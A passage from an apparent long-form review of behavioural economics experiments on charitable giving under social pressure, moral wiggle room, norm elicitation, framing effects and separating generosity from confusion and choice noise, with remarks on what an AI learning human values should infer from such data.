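*W* is the household's money and *g* is its gift. The altruism weight *a* differs between households, and Γ controls how quickly an extra dollar of giving loses its appeal. *S* is the cost of social pressure for each dollar by which the gift falls short of $10. A separate experiment tested how readily people stay home for money by offering households up to $10 to answer a survey.

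The estimated value of *a* is zero for about three quarters of households, and Γ is estimated at 10.6. Refusing to give anything is as unpleasant as losing $3.75 when the request is for the hospital, and $1.44 when it is for the hurricane centre. The hospital's value of *S* is therefore 0.375.

For someone with *a* = 12, the best gift below $10 satisfies *a*/(Γ + *g*) + *S* = 1. This person would give $1.40 without pressure and $8.60 under pressure from the hospital's solicitor. They get about $7.10 worth of pleasure from giving $8.60, but they pay the $8.60 and still feel 50 cents' worth of pressure. The visit leaves them $2 worse off, so they would pay $2 to avoid it even though they like giving to the hospital.

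Such people explain why, according to the model, 75 percent of the hospital's donors would have given something without pressure, but only 52 percent were glad of the visit. Without pressure, 73 percent of the money would still have come in. The share of donors who were glad stays close to half under other assumptions about how altruism varies between households, but the cost of refusing the hospital ranges from $2.42 to $5.00.

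The model also implies that only 34 percent of households noticed and remembered the flyer. The people who still gave in the third group therefore include some who would have ticked the box if they had seen it. About two thirds of donors still gave when the flyer had the box, but this doesn't mean that two thirds gave willingly.

If a third of households noticed the flyer and half of donors wanted to avoid the visit, the box should have removed about a sixth of donors, but the measured fall was about twice that. The measurement is imprecise enough to allow for this gap, but the model may be missing something. The model also doesn't separate altruism from warm glow among the willing donors, and DellaVigna and colleagues caution that people may have different motives for the gifts they plan themselves.

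### Choosing not to know

People can also stay in the game and avoid finding out how their choice affects the other player. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang gave dictators two options. The dictator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Payoffs conflict | Payoffs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| Option B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

In the baseline, dictators saw that the payoffs conflicted. In the other treatment, they knew only that the two payoff columns were equally likely, and could click for free to see which applied. Only 56 percent clicked. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that 26 percent chose selfishly in the baseline and 63 percent did so when the payoffs were initially hidden, so the share of fair choices fell by about half. The freedom to act selfishly without appearing selfish, even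 to oneself, became known as moral wiggle room.

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Vu and colleagues estimated that the option to remain ignorant reduces generous choices by about 15.6 percentage points. Since those who don't look choose the selfish option more often, they concluded that people avoid the information mainly for selfish reasons. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, object that anyone who doesn't look has a reason to choose A, because the recipient gets $3 on average either way and A pays the dictator a dollar more.

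An altruist should look at the recipient's payoffs, but may not gain much by it. When the payoffs conflict, someone who values each of the recipient's dollars at 50 cents gives up $1 by choosing B and gets $2 worth of satisfaction from the recipient's extra $4, a net gain of $1. Payoffs conflict half the time, so looking is worth 50 cents on average. Many online experiments divide the payoffs by ten, which reduces the value of looking to 5 cents. Slight laziness could then stop an altruist from looking.

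### How not looking can protect a self-image

Image can matter even when no one else is watching. Grossman and van der Weele (2017) proposed a self-signalling model, in which people are unsure how much they care about others and judge themselves by what they have done. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* compares this to having two selves at different times, one of whom looks back with an imperfect memory.

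Suppose someone values each dollar the recipient gets at 10 cents. To protect their self-image, this person would give up 80 cents to avoid knowingly making the selfish choice, but only 20 cents to avoid choosing A without looking. If the payoffs are visible and conflict, choosing B costs the person a dollar, but it gives the recipient $4 more, which the person values at 40 cents, and avoids the harm to self-image, which is worth another 80 cents. These benefits total $1.20, so the person chooses B.

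When the payoffs are hidden, looking would lead the person to choose B, as before, half the time, at an average cost of 30 cents after counting the benefit to the recipient. Looking would protect only 20 cents' worth of self-image, so the person doesn't look. The model therefore explains how someone can be fair when told the facts but selfish when able to avoid learning them.

Not looking protects a person's self-image only if it is a believable excuse. If only selfish people failed to look, not looking would hurt a person's self-image almost as much as an openly selfish choice. Some people don't look because they are inattentive, which makes the excuse more believable.

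Grossman and van der Weele found in experiments that many people would look at the payoffs after deciding but not before, and that some would pay to remain ignorant of them. Laziness doesn't explain either result well.

### How much avoidance is about image

Researchers usually measured image-driven avoidance by taking the share of people who did not look and subtracting the share who chose selfishly when they knew the payoffs. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) point out that this measure can be too low, because selfish people may also avoid the facts to protect their image, or too high, because people who aren't selfish may fail to look out of confusion.

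Exley and Kessler ran six studies with 6,421 participants, comparing the ordinary game with a version in which the dictator's payoff went to a third person. Participants could not be selfish in that version, so they did not need an excuse, but 41 to 56 percent still did not look, compared with 62 to 73 percent in the ordinary game. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to image concern, which by this measure accounts for 14 to 34 percent of avoidance. The older calculation, which was possible in five of the studies, gave 40 to 56 percent.

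Exley and Kessler tested whether people simply pay less attention when their own money isn't at stake by running another version in which the decision-maker received both payoffs. Not looking and choosing A paid 90 cents on average, while looking first and choosing the better option paid $1.05. Still, 55 percent did not look. These people are unlikely to have been indifferent to their own money or worried about seeming selfish. Low stakes don't explain the avoidance either, since it was just as common when the payoffs were ten times larger.

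How the experimenters presented the choice mattered much more. On the usual screen, people can pick A or B immediately or click to see the payoffs. When Exley and Kessler made people decide whether to look before they could choose, the share who avoided looking in the ordinary game fell from 65 to 21 percent. So a value learner shouldn't conclude from one missed click that a person doesn't care. When participants could see that one option was better for both people, 97 percent chose it.

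Comparing groups gives only an average and can't show why a particular person didn't look. Tho Pesch and colleagues therefore had 878 people make decisions in several versions of the experiment over about ten days, with charities as recipients. They collected the data in 2022 and published the results in July 2026. The option not to know reduced generous choices by 12 percentage points from a baseline of about 77 percent, which left about 84 percent as many generous choices.

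When people's own money was at stake, 23 percent chose not to look. That fell to 20 percent when they divided money between two charities and had to weigh fairness against a larger total, and to 13 percent when one option was simply better. A third of the avoidance in the own-money version came from people who didn't look in any version, probably because they were inattentive or uninterested. Another 19 percent of that avoidance came from people who looked only when there was no trade-off to make.

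Only 21 percent of the avoidance came from people who closely fitted the moral wiggle room account. They avoided looking at the payoffs only when their own money was at stake, and they chose generously when they saw the payoffs but selfishly when they could avoid seeing them. Exley and Kessler's method of comparing averages would have given 9 percent for the same data, because some people avoided looking only when choosing between two charities, which offset those who did so only when their own money was at stake.

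These categories are approximate, since each person made only one decision of each kind, and about 3 percent of participants were generous only when they could avoid the facts. Among those who avoided the facts at least once, 16 percent did so only when choosing between the two charities. This group scored higher on measures of concern for others than those who fitted the selfish pattern of avoidance, and may have found it hard to choose between a fairer division and a larger total.

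## Keeping the money fixed and changing the options or the words

A dictator who gives a stranger $2, when he could have given nothing, prefers the first outcome to the second. Suppose the experimenter adds the option of taking $1 of the stranger's own money. If only payoffs matter, the dictator might switch to taking the dollar but should never switch to giving nothing, because the payoffs from giving $2 and from giving nothing are the same as before. So experimenters can keep the money the same and change the other options or the wording to test every payoff-based formula at once, without estimating anyone's weights.

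### Adding the option to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave every participant $5 and each dictator another $5 to share. Some dictators could only give, and others could also take. In another group, both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What dictators could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
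| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, all money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that about 20 percent of the dictators who could take $1 did so. Even if all of them would otherwise have given, a payoff-based theory could explain a fall in giving of at most 20 points. Giving actually fell by 36 points, and the share of dictators who neither gave nor took rose from 29 to about 45 percent, which no payoff-based theory can explain. That rise could be due to chance, because the group that could not take had only 24 dictators. But Bardsley had found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, and in 2013 Cappelen and colleagues saw giving fall from 74 to 34 percent.

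The steeper fall in the third row is weaker evidence against payoff-based theories, because at least half of those dictators took $4.50 or more, and such theories allow people to prefer taking to giving. The difference between the last two rows is stronger evidence, because a formula that contains only payoffs does not include where the money came from. The possible payoffs are identical in both rows, but when the players had earned the money, two thirds of dictators left it where it was and only 28 percent took any.

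List suggests that the available options change the social norm. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the ordinary game, but it looks restrained when the dictator could have taken money. Guilt aversion could also explain the change, since recipients may expect less from someone who is allowed to take from them. In Abraham and Krčál (2026), *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, the share of givers fell from 64 to 42 percent when dictators could also take. Dictators thought that recipients expected to gain about €1 when taking wasn't allowed and to lose about 70 cents when it was. But they reported these beliefs after choosing, so the false-consensus effect could also explain the difference in beliefs.

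In two further treatments, recipients chose whether to enter the game. The option to take money then reduced the share of people who gave only from 50 to 43 percent. Abraham and Krčál suggest that this version measures altruism more reliably because it resembles a request for help. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference between this fall and the earlier one is not statistically significant. This fall was also smaller mainly because fewer people gave without the option to take than in the earlier treatments, and hardly more gave with it.

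Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, found the effect of taking options among 165 people in Botswana who played the dictator, so it isn't confined to Western students. The effect does seem to depend on who receives the money. In *On the interpretation of giving in dictator games when the recipient …*, the option to take made people much less generous to an anonymous partner but not to a charity. When the recipient was a charity, the most common choice was to give everything.

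### Measuring what people consider appropriate

To test whether norms explain such changes, an experimenter has to measure the norm without looking at how much people give. Krupka and Weber did this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), using two games with the same eleven possible outcomes. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. A dictator who ends up with $8 has given $2 in the standard game or taken $3 in the bully game.

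Krupka and Weber asked 199 people, who never played either game, to rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. The bonus rewards people for giving the rating they expect others to give, and a shared norm is the obvious guide to what that will be.

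The ratings, scored from −1 to 1, enter a utility function that can be written in dollars as

*U* = *x* + *hN*

where *x* is the dictator's payoff, *N* is the average rating of the action and *h* is how much the dictator cares about the norm. From the choices of 106 other people, Krupka and Weber estimated a value of *h* equivalent to $2.83. A typical dictator would therefore give up twice that, $5.66, to do something very appropriate rather than something very inappropriate. The table applies this value to the outcomes that leave the dictator with at least half.

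| Dictator, recipient | Rating, standard | Rating, bully | Utility, standard | Utility, bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 | $7.73 | $7.45 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 | $7.19 | $6.65 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 | $6.75 | $6.10 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 | $6.55 | $5.92 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 | $6.40 | $5.75 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | $7.46 | $7.63 |

The best choice changes from keeping everything in the standard game to splitting equally in the bully game. The ratings also fall most for the outcomes in between. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more people would split equally in the bully game, and that those who kept more than half would be more likely to keep everything. Both predictions were correct. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17 percent split equally in the standard game and 37 percent in the bully game. Among those who kept more than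 half, 40 percent kept everything in the standard game and 52 percent in the bully game.

The formula gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size. Krupka and Weber allow for randomness in people's choices by assuming that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. With their estimates, the formula implies that about 19 percent of all dictators split equally in the standard game and 27 percent in the bully game. The actual figures were 15 and 33 percent.

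Krupka and Weber also had people rate how appropriate the actions in earlier experiments were. Keeping all the money scored −0.75 in List's ordinary game but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken $1. In the game that Lazear and colleagues let people avoid, leaving with $10 scored −0.07, while staying and keeping $10 scored −0.82. Norms can therefore also explain the quiet exits that the previous section attributed to image concern. The ratings cannot separate the two explanations, because doing something others consider inappropriate also makes a person look bad. Using the weights from their own experiment, Krupka and Weber correctly predicted how choices would shift in both studies, but they predicted more fairness in List's game than people showed. People in that game would give up only $2.67 to comply with the norm, perhaps because they were dividing $5 rather than $10.

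### Whether a norm can explain anything at all

An economist who sees people behave differently in two games can always say the norm changed. If the only evidence for the norm is the behavior it is supposed to explain, no result could count against the theory.

Krupka and Weber reply that the ratings came from different people, who had no choices of their own to justify, and that these ratings produced the predictions for the bully game. The same weights also had to fit both games. This reply is weaker for the older experiments, because List and Lazear had already published their results. The raters don't seem to have been guessing what most people would do, since 83 percent of them called an equal split very appropriate in the standard game, yet few dictators chose one. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) collected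 ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake, and found that they varied little with the rater's role.

The ratings have also held up in a replication. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) had 751 Americans rate the standard and bully games by five methods. Under all five, people rated taking as less appropriate than not giving. About half of those given Krupka and Weber's task misunderstood it at first. Simply asking people how appropriate each action was, without a bonus, produced a gap between the games about twice as large as Krupka and Weber's task did. These ratings also predicted the 2013 choices best, but only by a small margin. Huffman and colleagues warn that people may give more respectable answers when they aren't rewarded for accuracy, especially where norms are in dispute.

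The difference in *choices* between the two games is less well established. Capraro and colleagues list four studies that did not find people more generous when the money started with the recipient or was shared. But comparing average gifts is a weak test. With Krupka and Weber's estimates, the formula predicts that the recipient gets an average of $2.70 in the standard game and $2.88 in the bully game, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. A better test is whether fewer dictators leave the recipient with between $1 and $4 in the bully game. In the original experiment, 46 percent did so in the standard game and 28 percent in the bully game.

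Even a correct prediction doesn't show that people act *because* others would approve. Schram and Charness told dictators what other people thought they should do, and this advice made them more generous only when their choices were public. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, conclude that in private people mostly follow personal norms, their own standards of right and wrong. They also cite an experiment in which people gave much more in a dictator game if they had just been asked what they thought was morally right. Personal norms might explain why the plain ratings predicted choices well, since Huffman and colleagues suspect that such ratings partly reflect personal opinions.

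### Following a rule that helps nobody

The norm formula implies that people with a larger *h* should respond more to a change in the norm. Testing this requires measuring *h* outside the games. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed a task to do this, in which a figure walks past traffic lights towards a finishing line. Waiting at a red light costs the participant money, jumping it hurts nobody, and the only reason to wait is the instruction that "the rule is to wait" until the light turns green. In the original study, 62.5 percent of participants obeyed the rule.

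Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran simplified versions of the task in several experiments with 14,034 people. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The share who waited for the green light was 70 percent without questions checking that they understood the payoffs, and 58 percent with them. Inattention therefore explains some of the obedience but not most of it. Replacing the traffic light with an abstract grey area made little difference. Social preferences can't explain this behaviour, because nobody else gains or loses. On average participants gave up 48 percent of what they could have earned, compared with 28 percent in a typical dictator game.

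Such obedience matters here only if the same people also follow norms about money. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, used an even simpler task, in which the rule is to take the less profitable of two actions. Rule-followers made more norm-consistent choices in dictator games, and rates of rule-following were similar in five countries. The correlation supports the norm theory, but it could also come from a wish to please the experimenter, who states the rule in one task and hands out the money in the other. Rule-following also doesn't predict everything one might expect from the theory. In the ultimatum game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that rule-followers rejected low offers more often but did not make higher offers.

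### Changing only the label

Capraro and Rand changed only a few words between versions of their trade-off game, described in Capraro (2018), *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*. One person chooses between two allocations for three people. Either everyone gets 13 cents, or the chooser gets 15 cents and the others get 23 and 13. The experimenters call the equal allocation the "nice" choice for some participants, and the unequal allocation, which has the larger total, the "nice" choice for others. Other versions use the labels "more fair" and "less fair", or "more generous" and "less generous".

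In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the unequal allocation is worth 15 − 4α − β to the chooser, so an inequality-averse person picks equality if 4α + β is more than 2, whatever the options are called. Selfish people and those who care about efficiency should also ignore the labels and take the larger total. Only someone who wants to do the right thing, and uses the label as a guide to what that is, should switch when the labels change.

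Capraro reports that the labels had a massive effect, and that people who chose the "nice" option were also more likely to give in a dictator game and to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by not cooperating but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. But switching allocations changes the chooser's own payoff by only 2 cents. A word may easily tip a choice with so little at stake, so the result doesn't show how much people would pay to act on the label. They may also have read the label as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

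Capraro then used the game to test whether moral preferences explain behaviour in the ultimatum game. In a preliminary survey, 92 percent of people said that offering half was morally right, and 72 percent said the same of demanding at least half. In the main experiment, participants played both games. If moral preferences drive ultimatum game behaviour, the people who chose whichever allocation was called nice should have offered and demanded more. If inequality aversion drives it, the people who chose the equal allocation under either label should have offered and demanded more. Capraro found that inequality aversion best explained both offers and demands, that self-interest played a smaller part in offers, and that moral preferences had no causal effect.

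That conclusion is too strong for the design. Capraro changed the labels in the trade-off game, not in the ultimatum game, so the test shows only whether people who follow a label in one game behave differently in the other. Eriksson and colleagues changed the words in the ultimatum game itself. Responders turned down fewer offers when the option was called "reducing the proposer's payoff" than when it was called "rejecting the proposer's offer", and people judged the first to be more wrong. The money was the same in both cases, so inequality aversion alone cannot explain the difference.

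### Preferences over descriptions

Capraro and colleagues propose language-based preferences, in which utility depends on how people describe an action as well as on what everyone gets. "Taking $3" and "giving $2" can have different utilities even when both leave the dictator with $8. The proposal covers more than moral words. In an experiment by Ross and Ward, players of a prisoner's dilemma cooperated at different rates depending on whether it was called the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". That result is harder to interpret than the trade-off game's, because the name may change what players expect their partner to do, and someone who only wants to match a cooperative partner would respond to that expectation.

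If a utility function can give every description its own value, some set of values will fit any choices, which is also the weakness of a norm invented after the fact. To predict choices, the theory needs values for the words that are measured independently of those choices. Krupka and Weber's ratings are one source. Capraro and colleagues suggest sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative a text is, and a language model might be able to rate the options too.

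A value learner that gives people choices must also select the options and their wording. If it had run List's experiment and recorded only the amounts, adding the option to take $1 would have halved the share of people it classified as generous. To distinguish a change in what people want from a change in the question, it would need to vary the options and their wording, and record the full list as worded with every choice.

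## Telling motives from mistakes

All of these tests assume that people understood the game and chose what they wanted. In most public goods games, a selfish player should contribute nothing. Contributions can't go below zero, so any mistake a selfish player makes looks like generosity. If a fifth of the players contribute a random amount and the rest contribute nothing, the group gives 10 percent of its money on average, though nobody in it is generous.

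Mistakes can also resemble particular motives. Someone who contributes a random amount whatever the others do looks like a warm-glow giver, and someone who copies the group because they don't know what to do looks like a reciprocator. An economist who compares motives before measuring mistakes may therefore pick the theory that best describes the mistakes. An AI that learns people's values from such a theory will repeat their mistakes when it acts for them.

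### Paying players by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. Students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups and 60 new tokens each round. A player earned one cent for each token kept, while each token contributed earned all five group members half a cent.

In one condition, Andreoni paid players by rank. The player who earned the most in the game received 95 cents, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents. Contributing nothing was still the best way to come first, but contributing could not raise the group's total pay, which was always $4. Andreoni therefore counted contributions in this condition as confusion. Seeing a rank might itself change behaviour, so in another condition players saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings. Each condition had 40 students.

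| Condition | Contributed something in round 1 | In round 10 | Average, all rounds | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 80% | 55% | 72% | 44% |
| Rank shown, ordinary pay | 90% | 35% | 57% | 23% |
| Pay by rank | 65% | 7.5% | 26% | 13% |

The number of people who contributed when paid by rank measures confusion, and the number of additional contributors in the middle row measures kindness. Either could explain the gap between the first two rows. Averaged over the rounds, confusion accounts for 33 percent of contributors in the ordinary game and kindness for 43 percent, with 23 percent unclear. Andreoni summarizes this as cooperation being about half kindness and half confusion. Counting tokens instead of people gives a less definite answer, because nearly half of the tokens are unclear.

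The design probably overstates confusion. Payment by rank is harder to understand than ordinary payment. Andreoni's method also counts one student as confused even though he explained that he contributed everything in the last round because he wanted to "give others a chance".

### Playing with computers

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had each participant play in a group with three computers. Participants knew this, and learned before each decision how much the computers would contribute. No other player could gain from their contributions, but they still contributed 28.6 percent of their tokens, compared with 52.8 percent in groups of four people. Houser and Kurzban therefore attribute 54 percent of ordinary contributions to confusion. This estimate could be too low, because knowing the computers' contributions makes the game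 easier to understand. It could also be too high, because a participant might want to save the experimenters money. The sample was small, with 32 people playing computers and 20 playing each other.

The two experiments support different explanations of why contributions fall over time. Andreoni found that confusion accounted for 81 percent of cooperation in the first round and 14 percent in the last, while kindness first grew and then shrank. He suggested that kind players gave up when others did not respond. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, contributions fell from 46 to 14 percent when people played with computers, but only from 62 to 51 percent when they played with other people. If people were equally confused in both conditions, the drop in confusion explains the whole decline. Houser and Kurzban kept their groups together for all ten rounds, which may have given kind players less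 reason to give up.

Later work has not settled this. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about other players' decisions from information about a player's own payoffs, and concluded that the payoff information drives the decline. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a limited-information version, and concluded that simple learning cannot produce the usual pattern.

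Experiments with computer players also cast doubt on a common way of classifying people. Experimenters often ask participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Many say they would contribute more if others did, and economists call them conditional cooperators. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found the same types when the other players were computers, and found that people who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

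*The strategy method conflates confusion with conditional cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2021) reports a larger test, in which 845 people answered these questions once for human partners and once for computers. Sixty-nine percent conditionally cooperated with computers, and only 7 percent conditionally cooperated with humans while not cooperating with computers. On average, people contributed 89 percent as much to computers as to humans.

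This doesn't mean that 89 percent of generosity is confusion. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors acknowledge that asking people a long list of questions about what others might contribute suggests that their answers ought to change. Some people may also follow a norm of matching others even when it helps nobody, just as most people in the traffic-light experiments waited for a green light even though waiting was pointless. Custom may matter too, since *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) found that people in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while Americans cooperated less with AI agents.

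### The defence of social preferences

If people contribute because they don't know that contributing loses them money, they should stop when told. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some of their 93 students in Munich that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. These students still contributed 8.0 of their 20 points in their first decision, compared with 9.2 for students who got the standard instructions. About two thirds of the informed students were conditional cooperators, slightly more than in the other group.

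These contributions are hard to dismiss as ignorance. But the experiment can't show that confusion is unimportant, because it could reliably detect only a drop of at least 3.8 points, or about 40 percent. The two groups may also have understood the game about equally well, since the explanation did not significantly improve students' scores on the control questions and every student learned the correct answers before playing.

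In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly and required them to answer a quiz correctly before continuing. With this training, people contributed significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of types was different. By the study's own measure, at most 4 percent of participants misunderstood the game.

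That figure depends heavily on the question. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contributed 30 units. The 2016 experiment had asked whether the contribution that earns the most depends on what others contribute. The correct answer is no, but Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second study got the 2016 question wrong. Some may have thought that their own contribution could influence the others in the same round, and a selfish person who believed that might contribute as an investment.

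In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, and that their participants still contributed a substantial amount to computers. Wang and colleagues think social norms may explain those contributions. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, they argue that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it doesn't help interpret the many older ones in which nobody measured confusion.

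### Generous people who miscalculate

Generous people make mistakes too. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Capraro, Jordan and Rand, 2014), each person in a pair got 10 cents and could send any amount of it to the other. The experimenters multiplied whatever people sent by a number between 2 and 10. As the multiplier rose, fewer people sent nothing and more sent everything, as we would expect if people cared about efficiency. But 19 percent sent exactly half, and the multiplier had no significant effect on this share.

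Sending half is not especially fair in this game. If the multiplier is 5 and the partner sends nothing, someone who sends half (5 cents) ends up with 5 cents and the partner with 35. If both send the same amount, they end up equal, whatever the amount. Yet about a quarter of those who sent half said they wanted to be fair, although everyone had passed a test on the payoffs. A value learner that copied their choices would also send half, and might miss the fairness they wanted.

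### Choice noise and the softmax rule

People who understand a game still don't choose the same way every time. Economists usually describe this choice noise with the softmax rule, also called logit, in which the probability of choosing option *s* is

*P*(*s*) = exp(λ*U*(*s*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*s*′))

The sum runs over all the options, and λ measures how precisely the person chooses. When λ is zero, every option is equally likely. When λ is very large, the person almost always chooses the best option. In between, larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones.

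Suppose someone can pay $1 to give a stranger $3, and does so three times out of four. Let *w* be the value this person puts on each of the stranger's dollars, so giving changes their utility by 3*w* − 1. With two options, the softmax rule makes the odds of giving exp(λ(3*w* − 1)). The odds here are 3 to 1, so λ(3*w* − 1) = ln 3, or about 1.1. Many pairs of λ and *w* satisfy this equation, including the two in the table.

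| | Strong motive, much noise | Weak motive, little noise |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a stranger's dollar (*w*) | $0.90 | $0.40 |
| Precision (λ) | 0.65 | 5.5 |
| Pays $1 to give $3 | 75% | 75% |
| Pays $2 to give $3 | 61% | 1% |
| Takes a free dollar for themselves | 66% | more than 99% |

The choices in the last two rows would separate these two people, though watching the same choice a thousand more times would not. The free dollar is especially useful because it measures only noise, since nobody else's money is at stake. This works only if λ is the same in every choice. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality.

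If a value learner mistakes the person on the right for the one on the left, it will conclude that paying $2 to give $3 is a good deal and do it every time, although the person on the right almost never would. The opposite mistake would make it refuse gifts that the person on the left wants to make.

Even a player who chooses precisely can look generous when mistakes cost little. In Andreoni's game, contributing all 60 tokens costs a player only 30 cents, so a completely selfish player with a λ of 5.5 would contribute about 22 tokens on average, or 36 percent.

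Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated altruism from this kind of noise by independently varying how much a contributed token returned to the contributor and how much it paid the other players. When the contributor's return rises, a player loses less money by contributing by mistake, so even a selfish player contributes more. Raising the return to others leaves a selfish player's own payoffs the same, so it should not change their contributions, however noisy their choices are. Breitmoser (2012), in *Modeling choice and estimating utility in simple experimental games*, reanalysed the data and found that contributions rose by about 0.8 tokens out of 25 for each extra unit that a token paid to every other player, which noise alone cannot explain.

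### Where the error enters

Softmax is only one model of noise, and Breitmoser tested whether the choice of model changes which motives an economist finds. He used Andreoni and Miller's data, in which 176 dictators each made eight decisions, and kept the constant-elasticity utility function throughout. He then compared several assumptions about error:

- In a random behaviour model, people work out their best gift and then miss it by a random amount.
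- In a random taste model, people choose perfectly, but their concern for the other person fluctuates.
- In a random utility model, the utility of each option fluctuates. Softmax is the version in which these fluctuations are independent.
- An ordered random utility model lets neighbouring options fluctuate together. Someone who likes giving 30 tokens best will then rarely give 29 by mistake, which allows a sharp peak at the favourite gift.

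Breitmoser estimated how many types of people each model needed, then repeatedly fitted the models to some of the decisions and used them to predict the rest. The prediction error below is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave higher probabilities to the decisions people made.

| Error model | Types found in all the data | Types that held up in prediction | Prediction error |
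|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 6 | 4 | 2,917 |
| Random taste | 6 | 5 | 2,907 |
| Softmax | 7 | 7 | 3,113 |
| Ordered random utility | 7 | 7 | 2,820 |

The random behaviour, random taste and ordered models all classified roughly a quarter of people as strictly selfish and about 15 percent as strictly following maximin. These people made almost no errors, so the choice of error model mattered mainly for everyone else. The ordered model classified another 13 percent as following maximin noisily. The random taste model cannot represent such people, because someone who cares only about the lower payoff chooses the same gift however much weight they put on the other person. The random behaviour model identified a similar group in the full data, but the group disappeared when Breitmoser kept only the types that held up in prediction.

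The ordered model predicted the dictators' choices significantly better than any other model. Softmax predicted worse than the other three models in the table, but the types identified with it were stable. *Estimation of social preferences in generalized dictator games* (Breitmoser, 2013) analysed two sets of dictator data and also favoured the ordered model.

The result for public goods games is weaker. The ordered model beat softmax there but only tied with random behaviour and with a simple regression that included no theory of motives. The random taste model did worse than guessing that every contribution was equally likely. In both games, Breitmoser predicted new decisions by the same people, so the tests do not show whether the estimates would apply to other people.

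### Fast choices

Some researchers use response times to study motives, on the theory that quick choices reveal what people intuitively want. But people who hurry also make more mistakes. Suppose everyone is selfish and means to contribute nothing, but 20 percent of fast choosers and 5 percent of slow ones pick an amount at random. Fast choosers would then contribute 10 percent of their tokens on average and slow ones 2.5 percent, so generosity would look intuitive.

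An experimenter can check this by changing the payoffs so that a selfish player should contribute 80 percent. The same slips would then lower contributions to 74 percent for fast choosers and 78.5 percent for slow ones, and selfishness would seem intuitive instead. If people are generous by intuition, fast choosers should contribute more in both games, unless slips outweigh the effect.

Testing people's understanding helps less. *Is intuition really cooperative?*, which supports the view that intuition favours cooperation, paid participants 20 pence for each correct answer to questions about the game after they had made their contributions. Researchers can use such questions to identify people who never understood that contributing nothing pays best, but not people who knew this and chose too quickly to think about it.

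## One model for everyone or several types of people

A theory can correctly predict how many people in a group will share their money and still be wrong about which ones. This may not matter to someone forecasting the group's behaviour, but it matters for an AI that learns values, because the AI acts for one person at a time. Most experiments can't test whether a theory is right about individuals, because different people play each game.

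### The same people in four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play four games and analysed the choices of 61 of them. They used two of the games to measure each person's α and β, the weights Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives to being behind and being ahead.

To measure α, the experimenters asked responders in an ultimatum game which offers out of £20 they would accept. A responder whose lowest acceptable offer is £4.50 would end up £11 behind the proposer, so α is 4.5/11, or about 0.41. To measure β, the experimenters asked dictators to choose between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal amount for both. A dictator who is indifferent between keeping the £20 and both getting £11 would give up £9 to remove a £20 lead, so β is 9/20, or 0.45.

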